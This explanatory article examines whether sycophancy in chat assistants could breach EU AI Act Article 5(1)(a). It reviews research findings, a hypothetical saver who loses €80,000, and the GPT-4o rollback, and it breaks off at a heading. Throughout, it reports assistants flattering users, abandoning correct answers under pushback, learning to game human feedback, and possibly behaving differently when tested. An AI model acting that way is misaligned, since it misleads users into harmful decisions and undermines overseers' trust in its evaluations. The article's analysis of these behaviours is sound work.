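# Could sycophancy in chat assistants fall under legal bans on behavioural manipulation?

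## What sycophancy is, and what a ban on manipulation asks

Sycophancy in a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is the tendency to flatter, agree with or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests support. For example, an assistant might tell the owner of a weak business plan that the plan is brilliant, or apologise for a correct answer because the user objected to it. Researchers have measured this behaviour in assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Several laws now forbid AI systems or businesses to manipulate people's behaviour, and a few of them explicitly mention flattery. It is harder to tell whether the others cover it, because flattery is ordinarily an emergent behaviour, which the model acquires in training without developers having specified it.

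The word "sycophancy" fits the problem imperfectly because it suggests calculated insincerity for gain, which requires a person with a motive. In ancient Athens, a sycophant was someone who used false accusations for personal advantage (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, 2025). When applied to a language model, the word describes a pattern in the output and doesn't establish whether anyone, at the company or elsewhere, had a motive.

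### The forms it takes

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. The researchers asked the assistants factual questions and added a hesitant hint, along the lines of "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". A wrong hint lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. In a variant, the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. The assistants could name the right author when asked directly, but they frequently repeated the user's mistake, for example by attributing John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath.

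An assistant can also start with the right answer and give way under pushback. When challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers counted these admissions separately from wrong answers. Sycophancy can also take the form of praise for poor work, where there is often no single right answer to abandon. Sharma and colleagues therefore asked for comments on the same poem, argument or mathematical solution several times, changing only whether the user claimed to like it or to have written it. The feedback was more positive when the user claimed to like the piece and more negative when the user did not.

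Social sycophancy, which is the validation of a harmful plan or a flattering self-image, is probably the form that matters most for the law. The usual benchmark for it is ELEPHANT, by Myra Cheng and colleagues. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), ELEPHANT scores whether an assistant validates the user's emotions and perspective, answers indirectly where the user needs clear guidance, and accepts the user's framing of a situation when the framing is the problem. Some of the material comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. One test uses posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Another presents the same quarrel from each side in turn, and a sycophantic assistant absolves both parties.

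Agreement is fine when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only what they call inappropriate agreement, where the assistant endorses something the user believes, wants or thinks about themselves when it should have corrected the user, added a caveat or held its ground. This is the most useful definition for legal purposes because an accuser must say what the assistant should have answered instead.

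### How preference training rewards agreement

A developer starts with a model trained on an enormous corpus to predict text, then trains it on example conversations so that it answers questions (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training comes next. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict which answer people would pick and express that prediction as a score. The assistant then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

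This training can make an assistant sycophantic even though nobody instructs it to agree with the user. If the people who compare answers even slightly prefer those that share their views, the reward model learns that preference too. Training then pushes the assistant to exploit it, since agreeing is often easier than being right. Some developers have another AI model compare the answers, and some add a signal based on ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which played a part in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

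Sharma and colleagues checked whether the lean exists. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected, had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features (is answer A more truthful than B, more empathetic, closer to the user's beliefs?), and fitted a logistic regression:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they have it equally. Each α is that feature's weight, estimated from the human choices, and σ converts the sum to a probability. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from fitting, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made a response more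 likely to be chosen.

The reward model for Claude 2 also scored truthful answers higher in some cases and sycophantic ones higher in others. On 266 popular misconceptions, it scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher in 45% of cases. The researchers then sampled 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers they kept were sycophantic, compared with about 25% under an ideal scorer that always favoured the truth.

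So the 2023 evidence supports the claim that preference training contributes to sycophancy, but people have often repeated it as the claim that preference training is the cause. Two papers from late 2026 give evidence against the stronger claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three collections of human comparisons to measure how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by real users of a public website) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators in five countries). Much of the margin came from cases where the user was right. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it. The results seem to depend heavily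 on who rates the answers and what instructions they are given.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on each of three small open models whose developers had published a checkpoint after every stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that responsibility may lie less with human preferences than with developers' choices of training data. This is good evidence about those three models but weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, which are far larger and whose developers may optimise much harder against a reward. The results don't really contradict Sharma and colleagues, who had noticed that sycophancy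 was already present when reinforcement learning on Claude 2 began, and that some forms of it then grew.

A developer who asks only for a supportive assistant could also get a somewhat more sycophantic one, which makes intent hard to assign. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI model to write grading criteria for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model against twenty such sets of criteria, and against twenty others that rewarded the opposite qualities. Inappropriate agreement ended at 39.88% for the first group and 36.93% for the second. The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked the twenty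 qualities because they seemed likely to produce it. Random qualities moved the rate in both directions.

### How sycophantic current assistants are

Susceptibility to sycophancy varies widely between assistants. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested fourteen commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to invite undue agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, roughly as an assistant with a memory feature might, raised the rate in all fourteen models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These are stress tests with invented users, so the figures measure how easily a model can be led into undue agreement, not how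 often this happens in ordinary use. The study does not cover Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were Anthropic's newest models by November 2026.

Pushback can still make somewhat older models abandon correct answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then contradicted each answer. The models changed a correct verdict to a wrong one in 13% to 27.5% of trials, depending on the model. People do only slightly better than chance on this task, so models are presumably easier to sway on it than on a well-known fact such as the capital of France.

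Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic included sycophancy in its alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.5, and in June 2026 it described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. The same card recorded a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Developers can evidently overcorrect for sycophancy, and a law that punished every agreeable answer would give them a reason to do so.

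Company tests have their own weakness because models increasingly detect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts. The model's system card gives little or no estimate of which way that awareness pushed the behaviour. A good sycophancy score in a company's own tests is therefore weaker evidence about real conversations than it looks, though nobody has shown that such scores are wrong.

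### The dispute over measurement

The numbers above are not on the same scale, and some researchers doubt that they measure the same thing. SmolLM3, one of the small models that Yang and colleagues tested, scored 42.6% on a benchmark of caving to rebuttals, 74.5% on ELEPHANT and 91.7% on a benchmark of echoing the user's opinions. During training, the first score fell and the other two rose, so whether training made SmolLM3 more sycophantic depends on the definition of sycophancy.

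Small changes in a test's wording can also change its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audited SycEval, the rebuttal benchmark from which Yang and colleagues took their first test. SycEval had reported that models cave more when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards. But in its weaker rebuttals, only the early objection named a particular answer. When Gupta and colleagues named one in both cases, the result reversed in three of five set-ups. Moving the instruction about answer format from the rebuttal into the question raised caving by 19 points in one small model and lowered it by 7.8 points in another. The defence could use these findings to challenge a prosecution that relied on a single benchmark score.

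Batzner and colleagues make a more basic complaint, that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophancy, even though it is supposed to be about winning someone's approval. They sorted the studies into five methods (invented user profiles, "are you sure?" challenges, misleading keywords, misleading images, and a second AI model as judge). They suggest that researchers who leave people out should use the terms "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" instead. Later work has narrowed the gap only a little. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that their automated grader matched about 92% of human labels, but those labels came from the study's authors and other experts. How users perceive flattery matters because a ban on manipulation can treat a user who believes every word very differently from one who sees through it, or who enjoys it and ignores it.

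### What a ban on manipulation requires

Depending on the law, a court or regulator applying such a ban may have to decide what technique the assistant used, how that technique affected the user's decision, what harm followed, what kind of person the user was, and what the company intended. Sycophancy looks much more like manipulation on some of these questions than on others.

As a technique, flattery differs from politeness and persuasion. Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job and open a restaurant, but the numbers don't add up. A polite assistant may begin by praising the menu, but it still makes the problem with the numbers clear. A persuasive assistant gives reasons that the user can check and reject. A flattering assistant calls the plan inspired instead of giving reasons, and would have praised a worse plan just as warmly. This suggests a test, close to the one that Sharma and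 colleagues ran on poems, of keeping the work the same, changing only what the user seems to want to hear, and seeing whether the assistant's verdict changes. The line between politeness and sycophancy is not sharp, since an indirect answer that counts as sycophancy on ELEPHANT would be considered good manners in many offices.

The effect on the decision is harder for an accuser to show. Bans on manipulation typically require a material distortion, meaning a decision that the person would not otherwise have taken. Sycophancy mostly pushes people the way they were already leaning, so the would-be restaurateur might have resigned anyway. The accuser needs some reason to think that an honest answer would have changed the outcome, and that has to come from experiments on users rather than benchmarks of models.

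The laws differ most visibly on harm. The EU's AI Act sets a high threshold, roughly a serious adverse effect on health or finances that has happened or is reasonably likely. EU consumer law has no such threshold, and an unfair practice is unlawful if it is likely to change a consumer's decision about a product or service. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) collects press and research reports of financial and medical harm, emotional dependence, delusional thinking and self-harm, but someone would still have to show that flattery caused the harm in any given case.

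Some provisions protect everybody, while others protect only children or people made vulnerable by age, disability or poverty. This distinction matters because assistants do not treat all users alike. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 14.0% when the user seemed open to disagreement and 34.2% when the user did not. If that holds outside the laboratory, assistants agree most with the people least inclined to seek a second opinion.

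Laws differ on whether intent matters. Some require a purpose to manipulate, while under others it can be enough that a practice has the effect of deceiving people. Where purpose or knowledge counts, the evidence will mostly be in company files. Georgetown Law's list of open questions, written by two former technologists at US consumer regulators and a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, is a fair guide to what an investigator would request. The questions include what the company knew about sycophancy before release, whether executives' pay depends on user growth or daily messages per user, and whether the company has compared a sycophantic version with a less sycophantic one to see which kept more customers. A company that ran that comparison and released the more sycophantic version because it kept more customers would struggle to argue that the sycophancy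 was an accident of training.

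## The EU ban on manipulative AI techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour in a seriously harmful way. It is one of a handful of outright bans in Article 5 and has applied since 2 February 2025. The article does not mention flattery, so whether it covers sycophancy depends on how broadly those general terms are interpreted.

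The fullest account of what they mean is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), or the Guidelines for short. The Commission published them in February 2025 and, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), adopted them that July. They are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the article means. The Commission breaks the ban into four conditions:

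1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

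All four conditions must hold, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a legal analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this link as a fifth condition. Much of the argument in a case about flattery would probably be about this link.

Suppose a woman wants to put all of her €80,000 in savings into a shop for second-hand film cameras. Her spreadsheet shows that the shop must sell forty cameras a month to cover its costs, and she has been selling about five a month online. She pastes the plan into a general-purpose assistant and asks for its opinion. The assistant calls the plan bold and carefully researched and compliments her eye for cameras, but doesn't mention the gap between her current sales and the sales she needs. She signs a lease. A year later the shop has closed and she has lost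 her savings.

The company behind the assistant meets the first condition. It is the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the ban applies even if the assistant is free and the company is based outside the EU. The saver has no duties under the Act because she uses the assistant privately. The company can't avoid the ban by saying it never meant the assistant to give financial advice, since the Commission applies the ban to general-purpose systems and gives a general-purpose chatbot as an example. Research before release is exempt, but testing in real-world conditions is not, so a company that tested a more flattering version on some live users would already be subject to the ban.

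### Flattery that the user can see

Sycophancy does not fit the category of subliminal techniques well. The Commission's examples are mostly things like images that flash by too fast to register or sounds masked by other sounds, whereas the saver can read every word of the reply. A closer example is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content so that the person overlooks other content. An assistant does something similar when it dwells on the charm of the shop and skips the sales figures. But the saver would struggle to argue that the assistant hid the figures, because they came from her own spreadsheet.

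The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but the Commission describes them as techniques designed to influence behaviour, or that objectively aim to influence it, in ways that undermine a person's autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make someone easier to influence. Neither the company nor the system has to intend harm.

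The technique doesn't have to be secret either. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, extends the ban to influence that people notice but cannot control or resist. In any case, the saver can see that the assistant is praising her but not how little the praise depends on the plan, which she would need to know to discount it.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of what users write about sycophancy, describes people who noticed the flattery and from then on used the assistant only for practical tasks. Another user warned that sycophantic manipulation does you no good and added, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." One comment can't show how common this is, but it closely matches the situation in recital 29, where someone recognises the influence and gives in to it anyway.

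The harder problem is that nobody designed the assistant to flatter. The Commission says in its Guidelines that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. It says a system might learn to do this from training data that cont…ain many instances of manipulation, or by finding that manipulative answers "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback because people rate them highly. A footnote to that passage cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a paper by Denison and colleagues on models that tamper with their own reward. The passage is the best support in the Guidelines for treating sycophancy as a prohibited technique, since it describes the mechanism that researchers have proposed for sycophancy.

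Evidence about the system itself could strengthen the case. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation in long conversations, lists two kinds of sycophancy among its fifteen manipulation strategies. Its graders compare a model's reasoning with its reply. They record one kind when the reasoning identifies the user's belief as wrong but the reply endorses it, and the other when the model uses unrealistic praise to build false trust in pursuit of a goal. If the company's logs showed that the assistant had noted the gap between five sales and forty before writing its compliments, a regulator could much more easily argue that the reply objectively aimed to please the saver at the expense of informing her. Such a log isn't strictly necessary, because the Commission's definition does not require the system to know anything.

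Critics think the word "purposefully" is a mistake. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that it applies the criminal-law idea of a guilty mind to a statistical process. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reads it as requiring absolute proof of a manipulative purpose, which would exclude nearly all emergent behaviour from the ban. The Commission avoids both problems by asking what the technique objectively aims at. A company's lawyers would reply that the legislature must have included the word for a reason, and that it has no effect if the ban covers manipulation that was nobody's purpose. This is a respectable argument that the Court of Justice could accept.

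### Flattery as deception

A regulator might have a stronger case under "deceptive techniques" than under "manipulative" ones. The Commission reads "purposefully" as applying only to "manipulative", though the grammar would allow it to apply to both words. On the Commission's reading, a technique is deceptive if it presents false or misleading information with either the aim or the effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do, in a way that undermines their autonomy.

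Whether the assistant deceived the saver then depends largely on its exact words. "Bold" is an opinion, while "Forty cameras a month is realistic for a shop like yours" would be a false statement of fact and much easier to classify as deceptive. A reply that contains only true compliments but omits the one number that matters falls between the two. *Beyond Accuracy* argues that the ban misses such accurate but misleading output, which seems too pessimistic. The Commission's definition includes misleading information, and for the related idea of distorted behaviour the Commission borrows from consumer law, under which the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead through the way a business presents it. *Beyond Accuracy* also describes the ban as limited to manipulation that is intentional and subliminal, but subliminal techniques are only one of three alternatives,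 and a technique's effect can be enough without intention.

The company's best reply would be that the assistant made a mistake. The Commission accepts that a generative system which incidentally presents false information, or "hallucinates", may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider has told users about the system's limitations, has built in safeguards, and does not intend or deploy the system for sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections. These examples are illustrative and do not include money. A general-purpose assistant also regularly answers health questions, which makes it harder for its provider to argue that the system is not intended or deployed for sensitive contexts.

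A regulator could test for sycophancy by checking whether an assistant's errors lean towards what the user hopes to hear, since hallucinated errors can point in any direction. The regulator could submit the saver's spreadsheet twice, once as an excited owner and once as a sceptical relative who has been asked to lend the money. If the answer to the owner left out the sales gap and the answer to the relative opened with it, the omission would look less like a mistake and more like another of the Commission's examples, in which a system learns to deceive simply because deception improves its performance on the task.

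The Commission also counts as deceptive a system that recognises when it is being evaluated and suspends its bad behaviour until the test is over. An assistant would fit this description if it recognised its developer's sycophancy tests and so flattered less in them than in ordinary conversation. Nobody has shown that a current assistant does this, but there is evidence that models often notice tests, so it is worth checking.

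### The exception for incidental behaviour

The most important limit on the ban for companies comes from one sentence in the Guidelines. The Commission does not regard a system's "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour as a purposefully manipulative technique, as long as the provider has taken appropriate preventive and mitigating measures where significant harm is reasonably likely.

The Commission does not define "incidental". It makes more sense to read the word as "occasional", in contrast to a stable tendency that training has rewarded, than as "unintended". A company would argue for "unintended", because sycophancy is an unwanted by-product of training an assistant to be helpful. But the Commission says that the ban covers manipulation which a system learns by gaming human feedback, whether or not the provider intended it, and an exception for everything unintended would cancel that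 rule. If "incidental" means "occasional", the rate matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured widely different rates across models, and the best model's lapses look rare enough to be incidental, while the worst model's look too frequent.

The Future of Privacy Forum reads the ban as still applying unless the result was incidental and the provider also took appropriate preventive measures. The Commission suggests telling users clearly what the system can and cannot do, giving them controls, complying with other relevant laws, and following industry standards and current good practice. By late 2026, good practice plausibly includes testing for sycophancy before release, because leading developers already do this and publish the results.

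Testing for sycophancy carries a legal risk, since a bad result is also evidence that the company foresaw the problem. But avoiding the test would not help, because the Commission asks what the provider *could* reasonably have foreseen. A company is in the worst position if it measured a high rate of sycophancy and released the model without doing anything about it. A notice under the chat window saying that the assistant can make mistakes would help only a little, because it does not tell the saver that those mistakes are likely to lean towards what she wants to hear.

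### Whether the praise changed the decision

The third condition is that the technique has either the objective or the effect of substantially changing behaviour. The objective may be the provider's or the deployer's, and the Commission adds that it may also be a goal the system implicitly pursues. In most sycophancy cases a regulator would rely on the effect, because that avoids arguing over whose objective the flattery served.

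The Commission says that to make an informed decision, a person must understand the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may affect their own behaviour. The saver doesn't meet the last requirement if she doesn't know how readily the assistant praises. Her spreadsheet included the information about risk, but the assistant left it out of the second opinion she asked for.

The case depends on whether she would have gone ahead without the assistant's praise. If she had already signed the lease, the praise changed nothing and the case fails. The case is strongest if she was wavering and asked the assistant whether to go ahead. Most people probably fall somewhere in between, and for them it matters which decision the regulator picks. Someone who was always going to open the shop might, after an honest answer, have put in €30,000 and kept the rest, or shown the plan to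 an accountant first. It is therefore much easier to show that she would not have risked everything than that she would not have opened a shop.

According to the Commission, the regulator doesn't have to prove what this particular woman would have done. As in consumer law, it is enough that the technique is likely to have such an effect, or capable of it, given the circumstances, the available science and what is known about the system's real-world impact. This makes a breach considerably easier to prove, but it fits poorly with the text of the Act. Article 5(1)(a) refers to "causing" people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and applies the words "reasonably likely" only to the harm. EU consumer law, by contrast, expressly covers practices that are likely to distort behaviour. A court that read the Act literally could therefore require proof that a decision actually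 changed.

By default, the behaviour to imagine is that of the average member of the group the system affects. The Commission takes this standard from consumer law, where the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The Court of Justice held in *Compass Banca* (2024) that such a consumer's judgement may still suffer from constraints such as cognitive biases. That is one answer to a company that argues no circumspect person would stake €80,000 on a chatbot's compliment. Another is that the Commission allows the regulator to look at the individual where the influence is tailored to one person, because the average is then of little use. Sycophancy is often tailored in this sense. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a short user profile was enough to raise undue agreement, so an assistant that remembers months of the saver's hopes for the shop may well flatter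 her more than it would a stranger.

The Guidelines' closest example to the saver's case is a well-being chatbot meant to support a healthy lifestyle. Instead, it exploits some users' vulnerabilities and leads them into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water, and somebody has a heart attack. The Commission says this system would be prohibited even though the provider intended none of this. It is enough that the chatbot could distort certain users' behaviour in a seriously harmful way and that the provider had not taken appropriate measures to prevent it. Like the saver's assistant, the chatbot gives bad advice that nobody planned and that some people will predictably follow. But the weakest point in the case against sycophancy under this article is that the saver brought the plan herself, whereas the chatbot pushes its users into something they would not have done.

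### Whether the loss is significant harm

The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic, but it has to be significant. The Commission sets no minimum sum. The factors it lists are how severe the harm is, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether the damage is lasting or reversible. The saver's loss of €80,000 would very likely qualify because it is everything she has and may take her decades to replace, while the same loss would be an inconvenience for a rich investor. A wasted weekend or the loss of a few hundred euros would not be significant.

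If an assistant with hundreds of millions of users flattered every shopkeeper in the same position, it could do serious financial damage in total. The Commission considers the number of people affected when it judges whether harm is significant, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be material in each case, so a regulator could not build a case by adding up many trivial losses.

The harm need not have happened yet if it is reasonably likely. The key question for the Commission is whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took suitable steps to prevent it. No company can foresee this particular shop, but it can certainly foresee that people will ask its assistant whether to invest their savings, and that some of their plans will be bad. Harm from outside causes that the provider could neither control nor foresee does not count, so the loss would be excluded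 if the shop closed because the city dug up the street for eight months. The link between the praise and the loss is about as strong as it can be if the shop closed because it sold six cameras a month, as forecast in the spreadsheet.

The Commission recognises that psychological harm is harder to measure and may build up over time without being immediately apparent. Its example is a companion app that uses human-like features and emotional cues to influence users' feelings and opinions. The app makes users emotionally dependent and encourages something like addiction, which may result in suicidal behaviour or a danger to others. An assistant that validates everything a lonely person says could cause similar harm in much the same way.

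### Lawful persuasion and other limits

The Commission wants Article 5 read narrowly because violations of it interfere most with other people's freedom and bring the highest fines. It also says the ban does not cover lawful persuasion. In its account, persuasion is open about what the system is doing, appeals to reason and emotion with relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to weigh that information. Manipulation, by contrast, is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense. The Commission does not consider advertising manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it.

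By this account the saver's assistant did not persuade her lawfully, since it gave her no accurate information on the point that mattered. But it was not clearly manipulative either, because the company gains if she enjoys the conversation and keeps her subscription, and gains nothing from her bankruptcy. The Commission also gives weight to consent, and its example is a language-learning system that openly uses subliminal techniques on users who have agreed to them. If the saver had told the assistant to encourage her and not raise doubts, she would have a much weaker complaint. But it's hard to see how choosing a "friendly" personality could count as agreeing to a distorted assessment.

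The same distinction applies to health apps. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), on chatbots that support patients, considers it generally lawful for a chatbot to encourage someone to continue a treatment their doctor prescribed, as long as it does so without manipulation. A chatbot that exploited a patient's illness to impair their judgement could fall under the ban. For sycophancy, this suggests that warmth is safe when it encourages something sound. A chatbot's tone may be equally kind whether it encourages a patient to keep taking their tablets or agrees that they don't need them.

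The requirement of significant harm excludes more cases than any other condition. The Commission says that an AI companion whose human-like design increases user engagement is unlikely to cause significant harm, provided it uses no other manipulative practices likely to lead to serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. It also considers a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking to be outside the ban, because the health benefit outweighs any passing discomfort. By the same reasoning, nearly all everyday flattery can be lawful. Calling a dull poem luminous, or assuring someone that they won an argument with their sister, would fall well short of the harm required by Article 5(1)(a). The Future of Privacy Forum calls the overall threshold high and notes that parts of it are highly subjective.

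### Slow harm from long conversations

Unlike the saver's case, many of the worst stories about chatbots involve no single reply, decision or sum of money. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the ban is unlikely to prevent harm from prolonged conversations in which a chatbot reinforces someone's bad state of mind over weeks, months or years, through exchanges that each seem insignificant. He describes the chatbot as a mirror that learns the user's emotional state and reflects it back. He says the user comes to trust it because it feels like a companion who understands.

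One of Krook's cases is a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow holds the chatbot responsible. Krook thinks that on one reading the ban would cover the case, but that proving purposeful manipulation would be exceptionally difficult. The man was already in despair, so it would be hard to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. Another case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. When he wondered whether he could do it, his chatbot companion replied, "yes, yes you will". This is almost pure sycophancy, since the chatbot only reassured Chail about a plan he already had.

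Part of this criticism is now weaker. Krook relies on a recital from the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the Act, which he reads as replacing intention with reasonable foreseeability. The Commission reaches a similar result in the Guidelines, stating that no intention is needed, that cumulative effects count, and that the ban applies regardless of when harm from an addiction-like habit appears. On paper, the ban therefore covers harm that develops slowly, and Krook accepts that it extends to harm that accumulates.

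Proving a violation remains a serious problem. In a conversation of ten thousand messages, a regulator must show which messages made up the technique, which decision they distorted, and why the person's illness, isolation or circumstances don't explain the outcome just as well. Chat logs make this easier than it would be with a manipulative friend, because the whole relationship is in writing. It would also help to compare large numbers of people using more and less sycophantic versions of the assistant, but only the company can easily do that. Krook also doubts the usual remedy of telling people they are talking to a machine. They may form a close attachment anyway, and he points to evidence that such labels can deepen a user's trust.

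### The Commission's review of May 2026

Each year the European Commission must consider whether the list of prohibited practices needs changing. Most of the member states it consulted for its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), saw no need to amend the list. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to a public consultation proposed further bans. The Commission found one possible gap, for systems that generate sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Otherwise, it considered it too early to judge because nobody had practical experience of enforcing Article 5.

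One member state asked whether chatbots that offer emotional support, but don't count as medical devices, should join the Act's list of high-risk systems. The Commission answered that the most harmful ones "potentially" fall under the existing bans on manipulative techniques or on exploiting vulnerable people. It said much the same about AI companions and addictive design, and promised to monitor all of them. It named no product and did not explain how a regulator would prove the causal link.

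For people like the saver, the most relevant passage concerns fraud. The Commission accepts that the ban may cover AI systems used for scams, but only where the financial harm is significant and has a plausible causal link to the system. It intends to watch how member states interpret significant financial harm, which suggests that it has not yet settled on its own view. The review also has fairly little evidence on this subject. The Commission examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, using a database that gives only short summaries and relies mostly on press coverage, which would rarely include a chatbot that quietly praises bad business plans.

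### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower ceiling of 3% or €15 million that Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* applies to the separate duties of companies that make general-purpose models.

Accounts differ on when enforcement began. The first post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series gives 2 August 2025, while the Commission's review gives 2 August 2026. The dates probably differ because the Act's chapter on penalties took effect on the earlier date, and its chapter on market surveillance, which contains the procedures for investigating a system, took effect a year later. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) also gives the later date for when the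 Commission and national authorities started work.

National market surveillance authorities generally enforce the prohibitions. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, however, the AI Office, a part of the Commission, would probably do so, because the same company makes both the model and the assistant. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act that came into force in July 2026, would have given the AI Office sole charge of such products. Draft rules on the AI Office's fines also suggest that it would be the enforcer, since they cover both platform and model operators (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would each restart a five-year limitation period, up to a maximum of ten years. If a bank built its own financial adviser on another company's model, a national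 authority would more likely handle the case.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority, so the saver could report the assistant. A fine would not get her money back, so she would have to sue under other laws to recover it. She might also have to wait, because the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

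No case under Article 5(1)(a) appears to have become public by early December 2026. The incidents that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the first test of the rules involved AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking other companies, not flattery. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents.

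## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. The public record of the incident is detailed enough to test how the AI Act's ban on manipulation might apply. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin". He was delighted with the longer second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which reminded him of a good engineering report after an outage. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added much that the company had left out in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

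### A reward for being liked

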